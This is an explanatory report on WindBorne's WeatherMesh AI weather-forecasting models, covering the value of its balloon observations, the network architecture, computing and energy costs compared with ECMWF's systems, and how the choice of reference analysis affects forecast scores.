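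ECMWF's analysis did better at 00:00 and 12:00 UTC (Coordinated Universal Time) than at 06:00 and 18:00. The timing of radiosonde launches is a likely reason. In data counts from NCEP, the NOAA centre that runs the agency's global model, 93% of radiosonde reports from fixed land stations were for 00:00 or 12:00 (*AUGUST 2025 GDAS DATA DUMPS (RECEIVED)*, 2025). At those hours, ECMWF's analysis has a full set of new radiosondes, while WindBorne's network starts from a background that had few. At 06:00 and 18:00, WindBorne's network starts from an analysis rich in radiosonde data, and ECMWF has few new launches to add.

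### A new forecast every hour

WeatherMesh-6 starts a forecast cycle at 00:00, 06:00, 12:00 and 18:00 UTC each day. The first run of the midnight cycle, which WindBorne calls Flavor 0, begins at 00:00 with the observations available by then, and its forecasts are ready 30 to 40 minutes later. A new run begins each hour with another hour of observations, and the last, Flavor 5, begins at 05:00. IFS and AIFS forecasts for the same start time usually arrive between 05:00 and 06:00, so Flavor 4 is the last run whose forecasts are ready comfortably before them.

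WindBorne measured the value of these updates from January to March 2026, using about 190 cases. It compared its forecasts of wind speed three days ahead with the AIFS ensemble mean, at 100 metres above the ground, roughly the height of a wind turbine's hub. Flavor 0's RMSE was 7.4% lower than that of AIFS, and Flavor 5's was 11.4% lower.

The later runs use observations made after the forecast's nominal start time. A three-day forecast in the midnight cycle predicts the weather 72 hours after 00:00, but Flavor 5 includes data up to 05:00, so its forecast extends only 67 hours past its newest observations. ECMWF also uses later observations. WindBorne puts ECMWF's cutoff at three hours after the start time, and Burg and colleagues put it at four. The data used in Flavors 3 and 4 is therefore closest in age to the data used in AIFS.

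Flavor 0 has older observations than AIFS and is still 7.4% more accurate, so fresher data cannot account for most of WindBorne's lead in this comparison. The updates lower RMSE by about 4.3% between Flavor 0 and Flavor 5, which is not surprising. Rasp and colleagues' rough conversion equates 5% lower error with six hours of lead time, so five hours would be worth about 4%. The two figures are for different variables and scores, but each update seems to help about as much as shortening the forecast by an hour.

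Wind-farm operators and energy traders still benefit, because they can act on a forecast at 00:40 and revise it every hour instead of waiting until 05:00 for the ECMWF forecast.

### One blizzard with and without the balloons

The hourly results and the test with WeatherMesh-4 do not show how much the balloons alone contribute, because both kinds of forecast also use new satellite and surface data. To measure the contribution of one type of observation, researchers run the same forecast with and without it, a method called data denial.

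Burg and colleagues, most of them from WindBorne, presented such an experiment at ECMWF's *2026 AR Recon workshop and 2nd Observational campaigns workshop* in Reading in the summer of 2026. They chose the blizzard that struck the north-eastern United States on 22 and 23 February 2026 and left up to 96 cm of snow in Rhode Island. Until shortly before the storm arrived, many operational models had put it too far east or missed how quickly it would strengthen. Part of the storm's energy came from a pocket of rotating air several kilometres up that crossed into the northern Rockies on 20 and 21 February. WindBorne had coordinated its flights with a US storm-reconnaissance programme and had a cluster of balloons in and around this pocket.

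The team ran WeatherMesh-6 from three start times, 60, 54 and 48 hours before the storm was strengthening fastest. From each, they made four 50-member ensemble forecasts: one with all the data, one without WindBorne's balloons, one without radiosondes and one without the ATMS satellite instrument. They accepted observations up to four hours after the start time.

Leaving out any one of the three made little difference. The storm's track in the ensemble mean shifted by at most 10 to 20 km, and its central pressure changed by no more than 0.15 hPa. Along the most populated part of the coast, three-hour precipitation in the ensemble mean differed by at most 0.25 to 0.4 mm. Individual members varied more, with track shifts of up to 60 or 70 km and three-hour precipitation differences of up to 4 mm at single grid points. Removing the radiosondes generally had the largest effect on the storm's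 track and intensity.

Near the upper-air disturbance and over part of Saskatchewan, leaving out the balloons changed the starting analysis more than leaving out radiosondes or ATMS did. The effect moved with the disturbance. By 30 to 36 hours into the forecast from 00:00 on 21 February, leaving out the balloons caused the largest change in the core of the trough (an elongated area of low pressure) driving the storm. Clusters of balloons elsewhere had less effect than radiosondes or ATMS.

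It is less clear whether the changes improved the forecast. Burg and colleagues compared the starting analysis with the ERA5 reanalysis and found the closest match when they left out the balloon data. This result alone is weak evidence about the balloons' accuracy, because ERA5 uses radiosondes but not WindBorne's data. In the temperature example, an accurate balloon reading would move the analysis from −20 to −18.4 °C, while a reanalysis without that reading might stay near −20 °C. The analysis without the balloon would then match the reanalysis better, even though the balloon reading was accurate.

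The later hours of the forecast are a fairer test, because by then ERA5 had new observations of the storm as it developed. The results were mixed. With the balloons, the forecast came closer to ERA5 in the core of the trough and in the timing of a smaller trough behind it. Without them, the errors were largest near the centre of the upper-level low and at the back of the main trough, and the area where the balloons helped grew as the storm matured. The presentation's conclusions mention slight improvements in how the trough developed, but in the same run, from 00:00 on 21 February, the balloons increased the error in more ensemble members than they reduced it.

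Other AI assimilation systems have produced similar results. *FuXiWeather2* (2026) reports that removing a satellite instrument's data generally increased its system's analysis error, measured against ERA5, although removing data from some instruments, including MWHS, reduced the error for some variables.

The experiment also removed only part of each source's contribution. The background began as an ECMWF analysis from 18 hours before the forecast. That analysis already contained information from radiosondes and satellites, so the run without radiosondes lost only the most recent launches. The experiment therefore probably understates the full value of the public observations.

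Minghua Zheng of the Center for Western Weather and Water Extremes at Scripps repeated the balloon comparison for a single start time in MPAS, a US physics model with a finer grid. Leaving out the balloons affected broadly the same places, but the effect was stronger and covered a larger area. Burg and colleagues had expected this because they were comparing an average of 50 AI forecasts with one physics forecast, and averaging smooths out small differences. The experiment cannot separate the effect of averaging from that of the type of model.

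Five days ahead, WeatherMesh-6's ensemble mean had given the best forecast of this storm's structure, track and strength among the leading operational ensembles, according to Burg and colleagues. But WindBorne had few balloons at that stage in the areas that mattered most to the forecast, so the balloons probably contributed little to its accuracy.

### Why one storm is too few

The effect of extra observations varies so much from storm to storm that a single case can be far above or below the average. Burg and colleagues also chose a storm in which balloons happened to surround an important disturbance, which they do not do on most days or in most places.

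NOAA also tested the value of drifting ocean buoys by removing all their data from its Global Forecast System (GFS) from 9 December 2025 to 28 February 2026. In one forecast that began on 29 January, the average error in sea-level pressure five days later rose by 40% in a selected region, from 2.37 to 3.33 hPa. Over the whole test, removing the buoys raised the RMSE by 15.4% at the start of the forecast but by only about 3% from two days onward, so the January case alone would greatly overstate the buoys' usual value.

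Aircraft dropsondes can also improve a single forecast much more than they improve forecasts on average. In one forecast from February 2026, they reduced the average precipitation error over a selected region by about 17%, while NOAA's averages for the western United States across 40 missions in the 2024 season show gains of roughly 2 to 3%. *Evaluation of GFSv16 for Near Real Time Data Impact Studies* (2026) finds that the value of dropsondes depends on the strength and path of each atmospheric river and on the mountains it meets.

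### Larger tests of the balloons

The best evidence on WindBorne's balloons comes from NOAA, which ran GFS with and without their data for two tropical storm seasons. *WindBorne Global Sounding Balloon Observations* (Hutchinson, Riedel and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The team included scientists from WindBorne and NOAA.

| | 6 August–9 October 2022 | 1 August–30 October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
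| Balloon flights | 167 | 134 |
| Soundings | 1,892 | 1,477 |
| Error in 500 hPa height, 4 to 7 days ahead | 1–3% lower | 1–3% lower |
| Error in tropical cyclone tracks, 5.5 days ahead | up to 18% lower | up to 15% lower |

These effects are large for fewer than 30 balloon soundings a day. Hutchinson and colleagues found statistically significant improvements in cyclone tracks in both years. WindBorne's *NOAA/EMC Case Study* (2024) reports that in 2023 the 15% figure was for the Atlantic, and that track errors in the eastern Pacific fell by 10% at nearly all lead times.

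However, the 18% and 15% are the best results at any lead time, and relatively few storms last long enough to count toward the 5.5-day average. The flights were also well placed, because in 2022 WindBorne was coordinating with NOAA's hurricane researchers and flying over the tropical Atlantic, where there are few other measurements of the upper air. The balloons helped less in winter. Wu, Tallapragada and colleagues (2024), in *The WindBorne Data Impact on GFS Forecasts*, found a relatively small effect on forecasts of atmospheric rivers in February and March 2022.

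For ordinary weather, the 1 to 3% improvement in 500 hPa height is the more useful figure. It is much smaller than WeatherMesh-6's overall lead over IFS, which WindBorne puts at between 15.1% and 23.8% depending on lead time. The balloons are therefore unlikely to account for most of that lead, though the comparison is indirect because GFS is a different model and the fleet was making about 1,000 soundings a day by June 2026. More balloons should improve forecasts further, but with diminishing returns where they cluster together or fly near radiosonde stations.

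NOAA began using WindBorne's balloons routinely in August 2025 as part of a wider upgrade. The National Weather Service's *Public Information Statement 25-23* (2025), which proposed the upgrade that April, also listed data from saildrones (uncrewed research boats), more satellite measurements and several bug fixes. Comparing GFS scores before and after the upgrade would therefore not isolate the balloons' effect. NOAA's presentation on the 2025–26 winter covers season-long tests of dropsondes and buoys, but not of WindBorne's balloons.

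WindBorne is well placed to run the missing experiment, which is to rerun its forecasts without balloon data. Burg and colleagues point out that such data-denial tests are much faster with an AI model than with a physics model. WindBorne's nine-month evaluation has about 1,100 six-hourly start times. At five minutes each, rerunning them all would take roughly four days, or longer if a full ensemble needs more time. The result would show directly how much of WeatherMesh-6's lead comes from data that only WindBorne has in full.

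### Dependence on public data

WeatherMesh-6 uses public data in three ways. It is trained on ERA5, it takes an ECMWF analysis as its first background, and most of the observations it adds are public. The ECMWF analysis also gives WeatherMesh-6 information from many observations that ECMWF assimilates but that are not among WindBorne's eleven types.

The balloons supplied only a small part of the observations during WindBorne's evaluation. In November 2025 the fleet travelled about 3,800 km vertically per day, according to Spisak and colleagues, enough for roughly 380 profiles 10 km deep. In August 2025, NCEP counted about 1,200 radiosonde reports a day from fixed land stations and 191,000 METAR reports from airports. Its radiosonde count is probably incomplete, since Adamkiewicz and Sushko give a figure of 2,000 launches a day. Satellites supply far more data than radiosondes or airports,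 but each measurement is less informative about conditions at a particular height.

WindBorne could reduce its dependence on ECMWF by using its own previous analysis as the background for each new one, and repeating this for weeks. Errors that a fresh ECMWF analysis currently removes might then build up, and only a long trial would show how serious they become. WindBorne could also switch to NOAA's analysis, which an earlier WeatherMesh could use, but it would still depend on a public product.

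In either case, WindBorne would still need the satellites and radiosondes. At present, if those networks were cut, WeatherMesh-6 would both lose some of its own observations and start from a poorer ECMWF analysis. More balloons could make up for some missing radiosondes, especially over the oceans, but not for the satellites' global coverage.

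## Computing the forecast, and what it costs

Data assimilation produces a starting state, which the forecasting network then moves forward in time. WeatherMesh-3, from 2025, is the latest version with both a full paper and released code, so it is the best guide to how WindBorne's network does this. WindBorne's most striking speed figures are also for a single WeatherMesh-3 forecast, which takes much less computation than the 128-member ensemble that WeatherMesh-6 produces.

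### From the weather grid to a latent grid

WeatherMesh-3 starts from a global grid of 1,036,800 points, in 720 rows and 1,440 columns spaced a quarter of a degree apart. At each point it takes in temperature, humidity, geopotential (a measure of the height of a pressure level) and two components of wind at 28 pressure levels, plus eight surface variables such as 2-metre temperature. This is 148 numbers per point, or about 153 million for the whole globe. At two bytes each, they take up roughly 300 megabytes.

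The encoder turns each 8-by-8 block of points into one latent point. The resulting grid has several stacked layers, each with 90 rows and 180 columns, or 16,200 points, about 220 km apart at the equator. Each latent point holds 1,024 learned numbers, so the compressed state still takes up about 200 megabytes in an example from Du and colleagues. This state can therefore hold far more detail than a two-degree weather map, such as the position of a front within a block.

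The encoder also takes in each point's latitude, longitude, elevation, and soil type, and whether it is land or sea. These inputs never change. The decoder produces 17 surface variables. Nine of them, including precipitation and the maximum and minimum temperature, are outputs only, because live analyses lack most of those nine.

### Moving the weather forward

WeatherMesh-3 has two networks called processors, one that advances the forecast six hours at a time and one that advances it one hour at a time. The model takes as many six-hour steps as fit into the lead time and covers the rest with one-hour steps. A 15-hour forecast takes two six-hour steps and three one-hour steps, and a 14-day forecast takes 56 six-hour steps. If WeatherMesh-6 uses the same steps, the 4.5-day forecast in WindBorne's headline result would take 18 six-hour steps.

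AI weather models typically decode the result of every step into ordinary weather variables, then encode it again for the next step. A 14-day forecast in six-hour steps takes 56 encodings and 56 decodings, each of which loses a little information. WeatherMesh-3 encodes the weather once and stays in latent space until it reaches the lead time the user wants, so a map for day 14 needs only one decoding. Producing a map every six hours still takes 56 decodings, but the decoded maps do not feed back into the forecast, so decoding errors do not build up.

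### Neighbourhood attention

Each processor has ten layers, and each layer updates every latent point using attention, the same weighing of inputs that WindBorne's assimilation network uses to merge observations. In ordinary attention, each point draws on every other point on the globe, which here would mean weighing 16,200 points on one level alone. Neighbourhood attention limits each point to a window of seven points north to south, seven east to west and five levels, or 245 points in total.

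The limit suits weather forecasting because the temperature in Paris six hours from now depends on the air over western Europe and the Atlantic and hardly at all on the air over New Zealand. The window is 14 degrees wide, or about 1,570 km at the equator. Information can move three points (six degrees) in each layer, so over ten layers it can move up to 60 degrees, or about 6,700 km at the equator. A jet stream blowing at 100 metres per second carries air only about 2,200 km in six hours.

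Earlier versions of WeatherMesh divided the grid into fixed blocks. A point at the edge of a block could exchange information with neighbours on one side only, until the next layer shifted the blocks. Neighbourhood attention instead uses a window centred on each point. Du and colleagues found that this made the forecasts significantly better, and it also runs faster and needs less memory. They join the eastern and western edges of the map so that the window can cross between them. The grid ends at the poles, so the window stops at the edge there and is no longer centred on the point.

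### Training the network to run for days

The table gives the stages in which Du and colleagues lengthened the training forecasts.

| Part of the network | Training steps | Longest lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder, six-hour processor and decoder | 42,000 | 12 hours, rising to 48 |
| The same three parts | 16,000 | 120 hours |
| One-hour processor only | 25,000 | 24 hours |

During the first stage, the lead-time limit rose to 24 hours after 1,000 steps, 30 hours after 15,000 and 48 hours after 30,000. At each training step, the network predicted the weather at several randomly chosen lead times, always including the longest one allowed. The lead time could also be zero hours, in which case the network encoded the weather and decoded it again. This trained the encoder and decoder to lose as little information as possible.

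Training on longer forecasts matters because a network trained only on single six-hour steps always starts from accurate data, whereas in use it starts every step after the first from its own slightly wrong output. Training over 20 steps in a row penalizes small errors that grow into large ones. Du and colleagues kept the encoder and decoder fixed when they trained the one-hour processor, so that both processors would use the same latent representation and could take turns in one forecast.

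A 14-day forecast takes 56 steps, nearly three times as many as the longest forecast used in training. Du and colleagues note that WeatherMesh-3 was relatively weak against AIFS at 14 days, especially for geopotential. Training on shorter forecasts may be one reason, but the researchers did not test this.

Training on long forecasts also takes a lot of memory. To correct the network, the training algorithm works backwards through the whole forecast and calculates how much each internal number contributed to the error. This requires storing the input to every layer. A six-day forecast passes through more than 200 layers, and at 200 megabytes each, the stored inputs would fill about 40 gigabytes. The graphics cards WindBorne used have only 24 gigabytes.

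For this reason, the first WeatherMesh trained only on forecasts of up to 24 hours, according to WindBorne's *How We Built Our Record-Breaking AI Model, WeatherMesh*. The company's engineers later wrote software that moves the stored inputs to the computer's main memory, which is much larger and cheaper, and brings each one back just before the algorithm needs it. The software removed the 24-hour limit without slowing training much, and WindBorne released it for others to use.

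### Switching from ERA5 to live analyses

Live analyses differ slightly from ERA5, so WeatherMesh-3 has a separate encoder for each of its two live sources, ECMWF and NOAA. Du and colleagues trained these encoders on analyses from March 2021 to February 2024.

WindBorne's *WeatherMesh-2 technical blog* describes how this works in the previous version, which has the same design. WindBorne left the processors and decoder unchanged and trained only the new encoders. Each encoder converts its analysis into latent space, the network adds the two results, and the forecast proceeds as before. Three years of data is much less than the four decades in ERA5, but the encoders only have to learn to translate a new kind of input, because the processors have already learned how weather develops.

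### An equal-area grid in WeatherMesh-4

The crowding of grid points towards the poles also wastes computing. A third of the points on a latitude–longitude grid lie beyond 60 degrees north or south, in regions that make up only 13% of the Earth's surface, so a third of the computing goes there. The attention window also narrows towards the poles, because its 14 degrees of longitude span 1,570 km at the equator but only about 630 km at the Arctic Circle.

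WeatherMesh-4, like WindBorne's assimilation network, uses HEALPix, an equal-area mesh that astronomers developed for mapping the sky. The mesh starts with 12 cells and repeatedly splits each cell into four. Du (2025), in *WeatherMesh-4 Technical Blog*, reports that WindBorne uses eight rounds of splitting for the weather itself, which give 786,432 cells about 25 km across. The latent grid uses five rounds, which give 12,288 cells about 200 km across. Each grid has 24% fewer points than its WeatherMesh-3 counterpart, at nearly the same spacing.

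WeatherMesh-4 was up to 42.4% more accurate than WeatherMesh-3 at a lead time of 15 days, and 32.8% more accurate for 2-metre temperature. It is unclear how much of this came from the new mesh, because Du compared an ensemble with a single forecast, and averaging an ensemble lowers the error by itself. WindBorne also changed other parts of the architecture and has not described them in full.

### The ensemble in WeatherMesh-6

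WindBorne's earlier ensembles relied on other forecasting centres for the differences between their members. The first WeatherMesh ran once from each of ECMWF's 51 starting states, and WeatherMesh-4 could also start from ECMWF's ensemble. WeatherMesh-6 generates these differences itself and runs 128 members forward in latent space.

WindBorne has not explained how WeatherMesh-6 works. In June 2026 it promised a technical report on the method, but in its late November announcement it still called the report "upcoming", and it does not appear to have published it. ECMWF's *WindBorne*, the company's page in a forecasting competition called AI Weather Quest, describes an ensemble model with an architecture similar to WeatherMesh-3 and random noise as an extra input. WindBorne trained this model on CRPS, which rewards an ensemble for being close to the truth and penalizes members for being too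 alike. The company does not say which version this was, so WeatherMesh-6 may work differently.

Every member of the WeatherMesh-6 ensemble starts from a slightly altered state, so the ensemble has no equivalent of ECMWF's control forecast. Customers can request a single "deterministic" forecast, but this is the first of the 128 members and is noticeably less accurate than the ensemble mean. WindBorne's technical specification, *WeatherMesh-6*, advises against using it where accuracy matters.

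The output is also much larger. WeatherMesh-6 forecasts 40 surface variables and five upper-air variables at 25 pressure levels, every three hours for 15 days. With 128 ensemble members, each run produces about 2.6 trillion numbers. Customers receive most variables as averages and measures of spread, and can download individual members' forecasts for only a few variables.

WindBorne added 24 variables with this version, including soil moisture, soil temperature, ground surface temperature, and several kinds of radiation and cloud. The soil variables could well help with the headline result. Over wet ground, some of the sun's energy evaporates water, so the air two metres up warms less than it would over dry ground, and soil stays wet or dry for days. WindBorne says the new variables fundamentally improve the model's ability to learn surface physics, but it has published no comparison of the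 model with and without them.

### Twelve seconds on one graphics card

WeatherMesh-3 makes a 14-day global forecast in 12 seconds on one Nvidia RTX 4090, a graphics card sold mainly for gaming. That is about 0.2 seconds per six-hour step. The model can run on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of graphics memory.

Du and colleagues calculate that this is roughly 143,000 times faster than a physics model, measured in node-seconds per hour of forecast. A node is one of the many computers that make up a supercomputer, and a node-second is one node working for one second. The unit measures how much computing a forecast uses, which can differ greatly from how long it takes. Ten nodes working for a minute and 600 nodes working for a second both use 600 node-seconds.

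Du and colleagues took their figure for physics models from a 2024 paper on Aurora, Microsoft's AI weather model. Their ratio implies that a 14-day physics forecast uses about 1.7 million node-seconds, or 477 node-hours. ECMWF's supercomputer has 80 racks for large parallel jobs (Treiber, *ECMWF Site Update*, 2024), with 96 nodes per rack (ECMWF, *Supercomputer facility*). Such a forecast would take less than four minutes on all 7,680 nodes at once. Because a supercomputer divides the work among many nodes, the wait for a physics forecast is not 143,000 times longer.

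### From one forecast to an ensemble

WeatherMesh-3 takes 12 seconds to make one forecast on an RTX 4090, but WeatherMesh-6 makes 128 forecasts. At WeatherMesh-3's speed, 128 forecasts would take about 26 minutes on one card, or just over three minutes on eight. Nvidia rates the card at 450 watts, so the job would use about 0.2 kilowatt-hours, not counting the rest of the computer.

A working forecasting service appears to need much more processor time. WindBorne's *WeatherMesh-5c Release Notes* (2025) reports that WeatherMesh-5c, the version before WeatherMesh-6, ran 24 members on eight graphics processors in 16 minutes. That is 128 processor-minutes, or 5.3 per member, about 27 times WeatherMesh-3's 12 seconds. Yet WindBorne describes WeatherMesh-5c as a third the size of the previous generation and about as accurate. The extra time may go into assimilation, more frequent output and preparing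 the data for customers, but WindBorne gives no breakdown.

If WeatherMesh-6 needed as much time per member as WeatherMesh-5c, 128 members would take about 11 processor-hours. Eight processors would need 85 minutes, and about 20 could finish within the 30 to 40 minutes that WindBorne reports for WeatherMesh-6. At 700 watts each, typical for a powerful data-centre processor, one run would use about 8 kilowatt-hours, roughly 40 times the figure in the RTX 4090 illustration. Both amounts are small, but the difference shows that the record speed of a single forecast can be a poor guide to the computing and energy needed to run a service.

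Burg and colleagues report that assimilation and a ten-day forecast take five minutes, but they don't give the number of processors or ensemble members, so we can't tell from that figure how much computing a full run needs. According to the specification, customers can expect data about an hour after a run's start time, somewhat later than the 30 to 40 minutes given in the announcement.

WindBorne says on its product page that WeatherMesh-6 produces forecasts in seconds and up to 100,000 times faster than physics models. Both figures are close to those for WeatherMesh-2, which took 12 seconds to produce a single 14-day forecast. Neither figure describes the full 128-member product. Du and colleagues used the 12 seconds to calculate a ratio of 143,000. Using WeatherMesh-5c's time per member instead would lower the ratio to about 5,000, assuming processors of similar speed.

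WindBorne generated an archive of past forecasts, from April 2025 to March 2026, using a faster way of running WeatherMesh-6 that left impossibly large precipitation and runoff values at some points. The live forecasts are not affected, but the archive covers WindBorne's whole evaluation period, so anyone using it to check precipitation scores would first have to remove the faulty values.

### ECMWF's supercomputer and its AI forecasts

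ECMWF runs IFS on a supercomputer in Bologna, Italy, with more than a million processor cores. ECMWF says the machine can perform about 30 million billion calculations a second. The physics ensemble needs this much computing power because of its fine grid. A history of ECMWF's models calculates that IFS, with 51 members, 137 vertical levels and a grid spacing of 9 km, represents 452 billion values at any one moment of the forecast. WeatherMesh-6 outputs about 22 billion. IFS also has to update its values every few minutes of forecast time, while WeatherMesh-3 can advance six hours in one step.

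Only part of the machine's time goes into forecasts for the public. ECMWF (2022) allocated 25% of it to operations, 50% to its own research and 25% to its member states. The Next Platform reported that the contract for the machine was worth more than €80 million over four years. A quarter of that amount works out to about €5 million a year, or €14,000 a day, for all operational work, including the daily analysis. This rough estimate leaves out staff and other costs.

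The best evidence on energy comes from ECMWF, because it operates both a physics model and an AI model. ECMWF reports that the AIFS ensemble produces forecasts more than ten times faster than the physics system, IFS, and uses about 1,000 times less energy. The energy saving is larger than the speedup because IFS runs on many more processors at once. If IFS takes ten times as long and uses 1,000 times as much energy, it draws about 100 times as much power while it runs.

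ECMWF has not published the number of kilowatt-hours behind the ratio, and the two ensembles serve different purposes. The Royal Meteorological Institute of Belgium calls the physics ensemble, with its finer grid, indispensable for high-resolution forecasts. Halving a physics model's grid spacing doubles the number of points in each horizontal direction and roughly halves the time step the model can take, so the computing increases about eightfold. By this rule, a physics ensemble on the 31 km grid of AIFS would need about one-fortieth of the computing that IFS needs at 9 km. The AI model's advantage on the same grid would then be closer to 25-fold than 1,000-fold.

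Which ratio matters depends on what the user needs. AIFS beats IFS on many measures despite its coarse 31 km grid, whereas a physics model at that resolution would be less accurate than IFS. The saving is therefore about 1,000-fold for someone who wants a good forecast of temperature or pressure over a large region. But a 31 km forecast is no substitute for a finer one when the user needs to know how wind changes from one valley to the next.

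Semafor's *AI weather startup outperforms official forecasts* was right that WindBorne's forecasts need far less powerful machines, if the claim refers to the forecast step. That step takes so little computing that WindBorne can run a large ensemble every hour. WeatherMesh-5c ran every 20 minutes and kept its eight processors busy for 16 of them.

### Training, ERA5 and the daily analysis

An AI forecast is cheap partly because much of the work happens beforehand. The table separates the main computing costs.

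| Cost | IFS | AIFS | WeatherMesh-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a network | none | paid by ECMWF | paid by WindBorne |
| Producing ERA5 | not needed to make a forecast | needed for training | needed for training |
| Daily analysis | ECMWF's physics-based assimilation | the same analysis | an ECMWF analysis, updated by WindBorne's network |
| Making the forecast | 51 members at 9 km | 51 members at 31 km | 128 members at about 25 km |

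WindBorne's early training costs were low. It built a cluster of 33 RTX 4090 cards for about $100,000 to train the first WeatherMesh. The company estimated that training took about one-fifteenth as much computing as GraphCast and one-tenth as much as Pangu-Weather. It based the estimate on the maximum speed of each project's hardware, so the ratios are approximate. Du and colleagues trained WeatherMesh-3 on only six RTX 4090 cards, but they do not report how long training took.

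Those figures are out of date. In *WindBorne Systems*, a customer story from the cloud-computing company DigitalOcean, co-founder Joan Creus-Costa says that WindBorne has mostly outgrown its gaming cards for training. It now rents clusters of more powerful processors and keeps over 100 terabytes of training data there. On its AI Weather Quest page, WindBorne lists 16 to 64 graphics processors for developing or running its models. It has not disclosed what WeatherMesh-6 cost to train.

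Training is a fixed cost, so the amount it adds to the cost of each forecast depends on how often the model runs. An hourly service makes 8,760 runs a year. If training and the experiments leading up to it cost $1 million, a hypothetical figure, they would add about $114 to each run over one year, which could easily exceed the cost of the run's electricity. A company that replaces its model every few months spreads the cost over fewer forecasts.

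ERA5 is a much larger undertaking, because ECMWF had to assimilate observations covering more than eight decades. WindBorne did not have to pay for that work, and using an existing archive adds almost nothing to its cost. Many researchers and other AI developers also use ERA5, so it would be unreasonable to attribute its whole cost to one company.

The daily analysis differs from training and ERA5 because someone has to pay for it again with every new forecast cycle. ECMWF's figure of 1,000 times less energy applies only to making a forecast. Suppose a forecasting centre spends 40% of its computing on the analysis and 60% on the forecast. These percentages are invented for illustration. If an AI model makes the forecast 1,000 times cheaper, the total cost falls by a factor of

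$$\frac{1}{0.4 + 0.6/1000} \approx 2.5$$

AI cuts the energy used to compute the forecast by 99.9%, but the centre still has to produce the analysis, so its total energy use would fall by 60%, and only if it switched off the physics ensemble. ECMWF still runs IFS alongside AIFS, so for now the AI forecasts slightly increase its total energy use.

WindBorne avoids most of the computing needed to produce an analysis by updating one that ECMWF has already computed. The forecasting system as a whole will still depend on that work until an AI assimilation system can use observations alone to produce an analysis as good as ECMWF's.

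## Choosing a record of the true weather to score against

Scoring a forecast requires a record of the actual weather, but no complete record exists. Thermometers cover only a small part of the globe, and the gridded records that cover all of it come from physics models corrected with observations. WindBorne scores every model against one such record, ERA5. Other researchers score each physics model against its own analysis, or compare forecasts with readings from weather stations.

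The choice of record matters most for surface temperature at short lead times. WindBorne's best-known result is in this area. Its 4.5-day forecast of 2-metre temperature matches the one-day forecast from IFS. On the same kind of test, an AI model from 2022 gains 2.4 days on IFS, but the gain falls to about six hours when IFS is scored against its own analysis.

### WindBorne's case for ERA5

Du and colleagues acknowledged in their WeatherMesh-3 paper that researchers commonly score IFS against its own analysis, but they scored both IFS and WeatherMesh-3 against ERA5, which they called the best representation of the truth. Du explained her reasoning more fully when WeatherMesh-4 was released. She thinks scoring each model against its own analysis made sense for comparing physics models with each other, partly because ERA5 comes from an older version of IFS. Once AI models were included, researchers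 were scoring them against ERA5 and the physics models against something else. Du argues that a score should reflect only how well a model predicts actual weather, not how close it comes to its own system's analysis.

A forecast and the analysis used to score it can share the same errors. Suppose a physics model always makes a remote valley 2 °C too cold, and no station there reports. The short forecast that feeds the analysis is 2 °C too cold, and with no reading to correct it, so is the analysis. Tomorrow's forecast, also 2 °C too cold, then gets a perfect score.

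ERA5 gives all models the same target, with a value for every grid point and every hour. WindBorne scores WeatherMesh-6 against it on its public scoreboard, and almost certainly used it for the headline figures too.

ERA5 may not be the best record available. ECMWF has run the 2016 version of IFS from ERA5 starting states, and Ben Bouallègue and colleagues found those forecasts less accurate than operational IFS forecasts. They attribute this to the operational analysis providing a better starting state, even when IFS runs on a coarser grid. If so, the operational analysis is closer to the real atmosphere than ERA5, at least for the upper-air variables they examined.

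### The case for each model's own analysis

*WeatherBench 2* (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark by Google and ECMWF researchers, takes the opposite approach from WindBorne. It scores AI models against ERA5 and IFS against the IFS analysis. IFS forecasts start from that analysis, which differs from ERA5, so scoring them against ERA5 would give them an error at hour zero. An AI model trained on ERA5 and started from it has no such error. For most variables, the effect of this mismatch fades as forecast errors grow, but for 2-metre temperature a difference remains at longer lead times. Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues think the likely cause is a bias between the two records.

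WeatherMesh-6 also begins with an ECMWF analysis, but it may not face the same handicap because it trained partly on ERA5. A network that learns to predict ERA5 also learns how ERA5 systematically differs from other analyses. If ERA5 is usually 1 °C warmer than IFS over some plateau, the network learns to forecast the warmer value, which improves its score against ERA5 whether or not the plateau is really that warm. WeatherMesh-3 could take in an IFS analysis and still produce ERA5-style temperatures because WindBorne kept its ERA5-trained decoder when adapting the model to live analyses.

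The same problem may affect AIFS. ECMWF trained it on both ERA5 and IFS analyses, so its surface temperatures may resemble the current IFS more than ERA5. This could be one reason why WeatherMesh-6's largest lead over AIFS, 32%, is close to its largest lead over IFS, 38%. Improvements to IFS can also worsen its score against ERA5. If ECMWF fixes a temperature bias that ERA5 still contains, IFS forecasts become more accurate but differ more from ERA5.

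Scoring each model against its own analysis has problems beyond the shared errors that Du raises. The official ECMWF analysis includes an extra step that corrects surface fields with station readings. Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues instead used the IFS forecast at hour zero, which lacks this step and differs mainly in surface temperature. IFS therefore has no error at hour zero, which makes it look better than it is during the first day. When Rasp, Babenko and colleagues compared WeatherNext 3 with the new AIFS, they scored each model against a slightly different version of the ECMWF starting state. They found that part of WeatherNext 3's lead on surface variables came from that choice and from interpolation between grids.

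### How ERA5 arrives at a 2-metre temperature

The equations in IFS do not directly predict the temperature two metres above the ground. As Christensen, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature identified using GraphCast*, explain, the model estimates it by interpolating between the temperature of the surface and that of the lowest layer of air in its grid. ERA5 then corrects this estimate with station readings, in a step separate from its main data assimilation:

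- It interpolates a short forecast to each station and adjusts for the difference in height between the station and the model's terrain, at 4.5 °C per kilometre.
- It rejects any reading more than 7.5 °C away from the forecast.
- At each grid point, it adds a weighted sum of the remaining differences at the 50 nearest stations.

The weights are based on assumed typical errors of 1.5 °C for the forecast and 2 °C for a station reading. The station error is larger than the thermometer's own error because a thermometer measures one spot, while ERA5 estimates the average over a grid cell about 31 km across. A lone station gets a weight of 2.25 / 6.25 = 0.36, using the formula for $K$ from the section on data assimilation. If the station reads 3 °C warmer than the forecast, ERA5's temperature at that point will be about 1.1 °C warmer than the forecast.

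An IFS forecast can therefore differ from ERA5 for reasons unrelated to how well it predicts the weather. It comes from a newer version of the model, has more detailed terrain, and isn't corrected with station observations from the time it predicts. Where the ground in the 9 km IFS grid is 300 metres lower than the smoother ground in ERA5, IFS should be about 1.4 °C warmer at the rate given above, and both temperatures may be right for their own heights.

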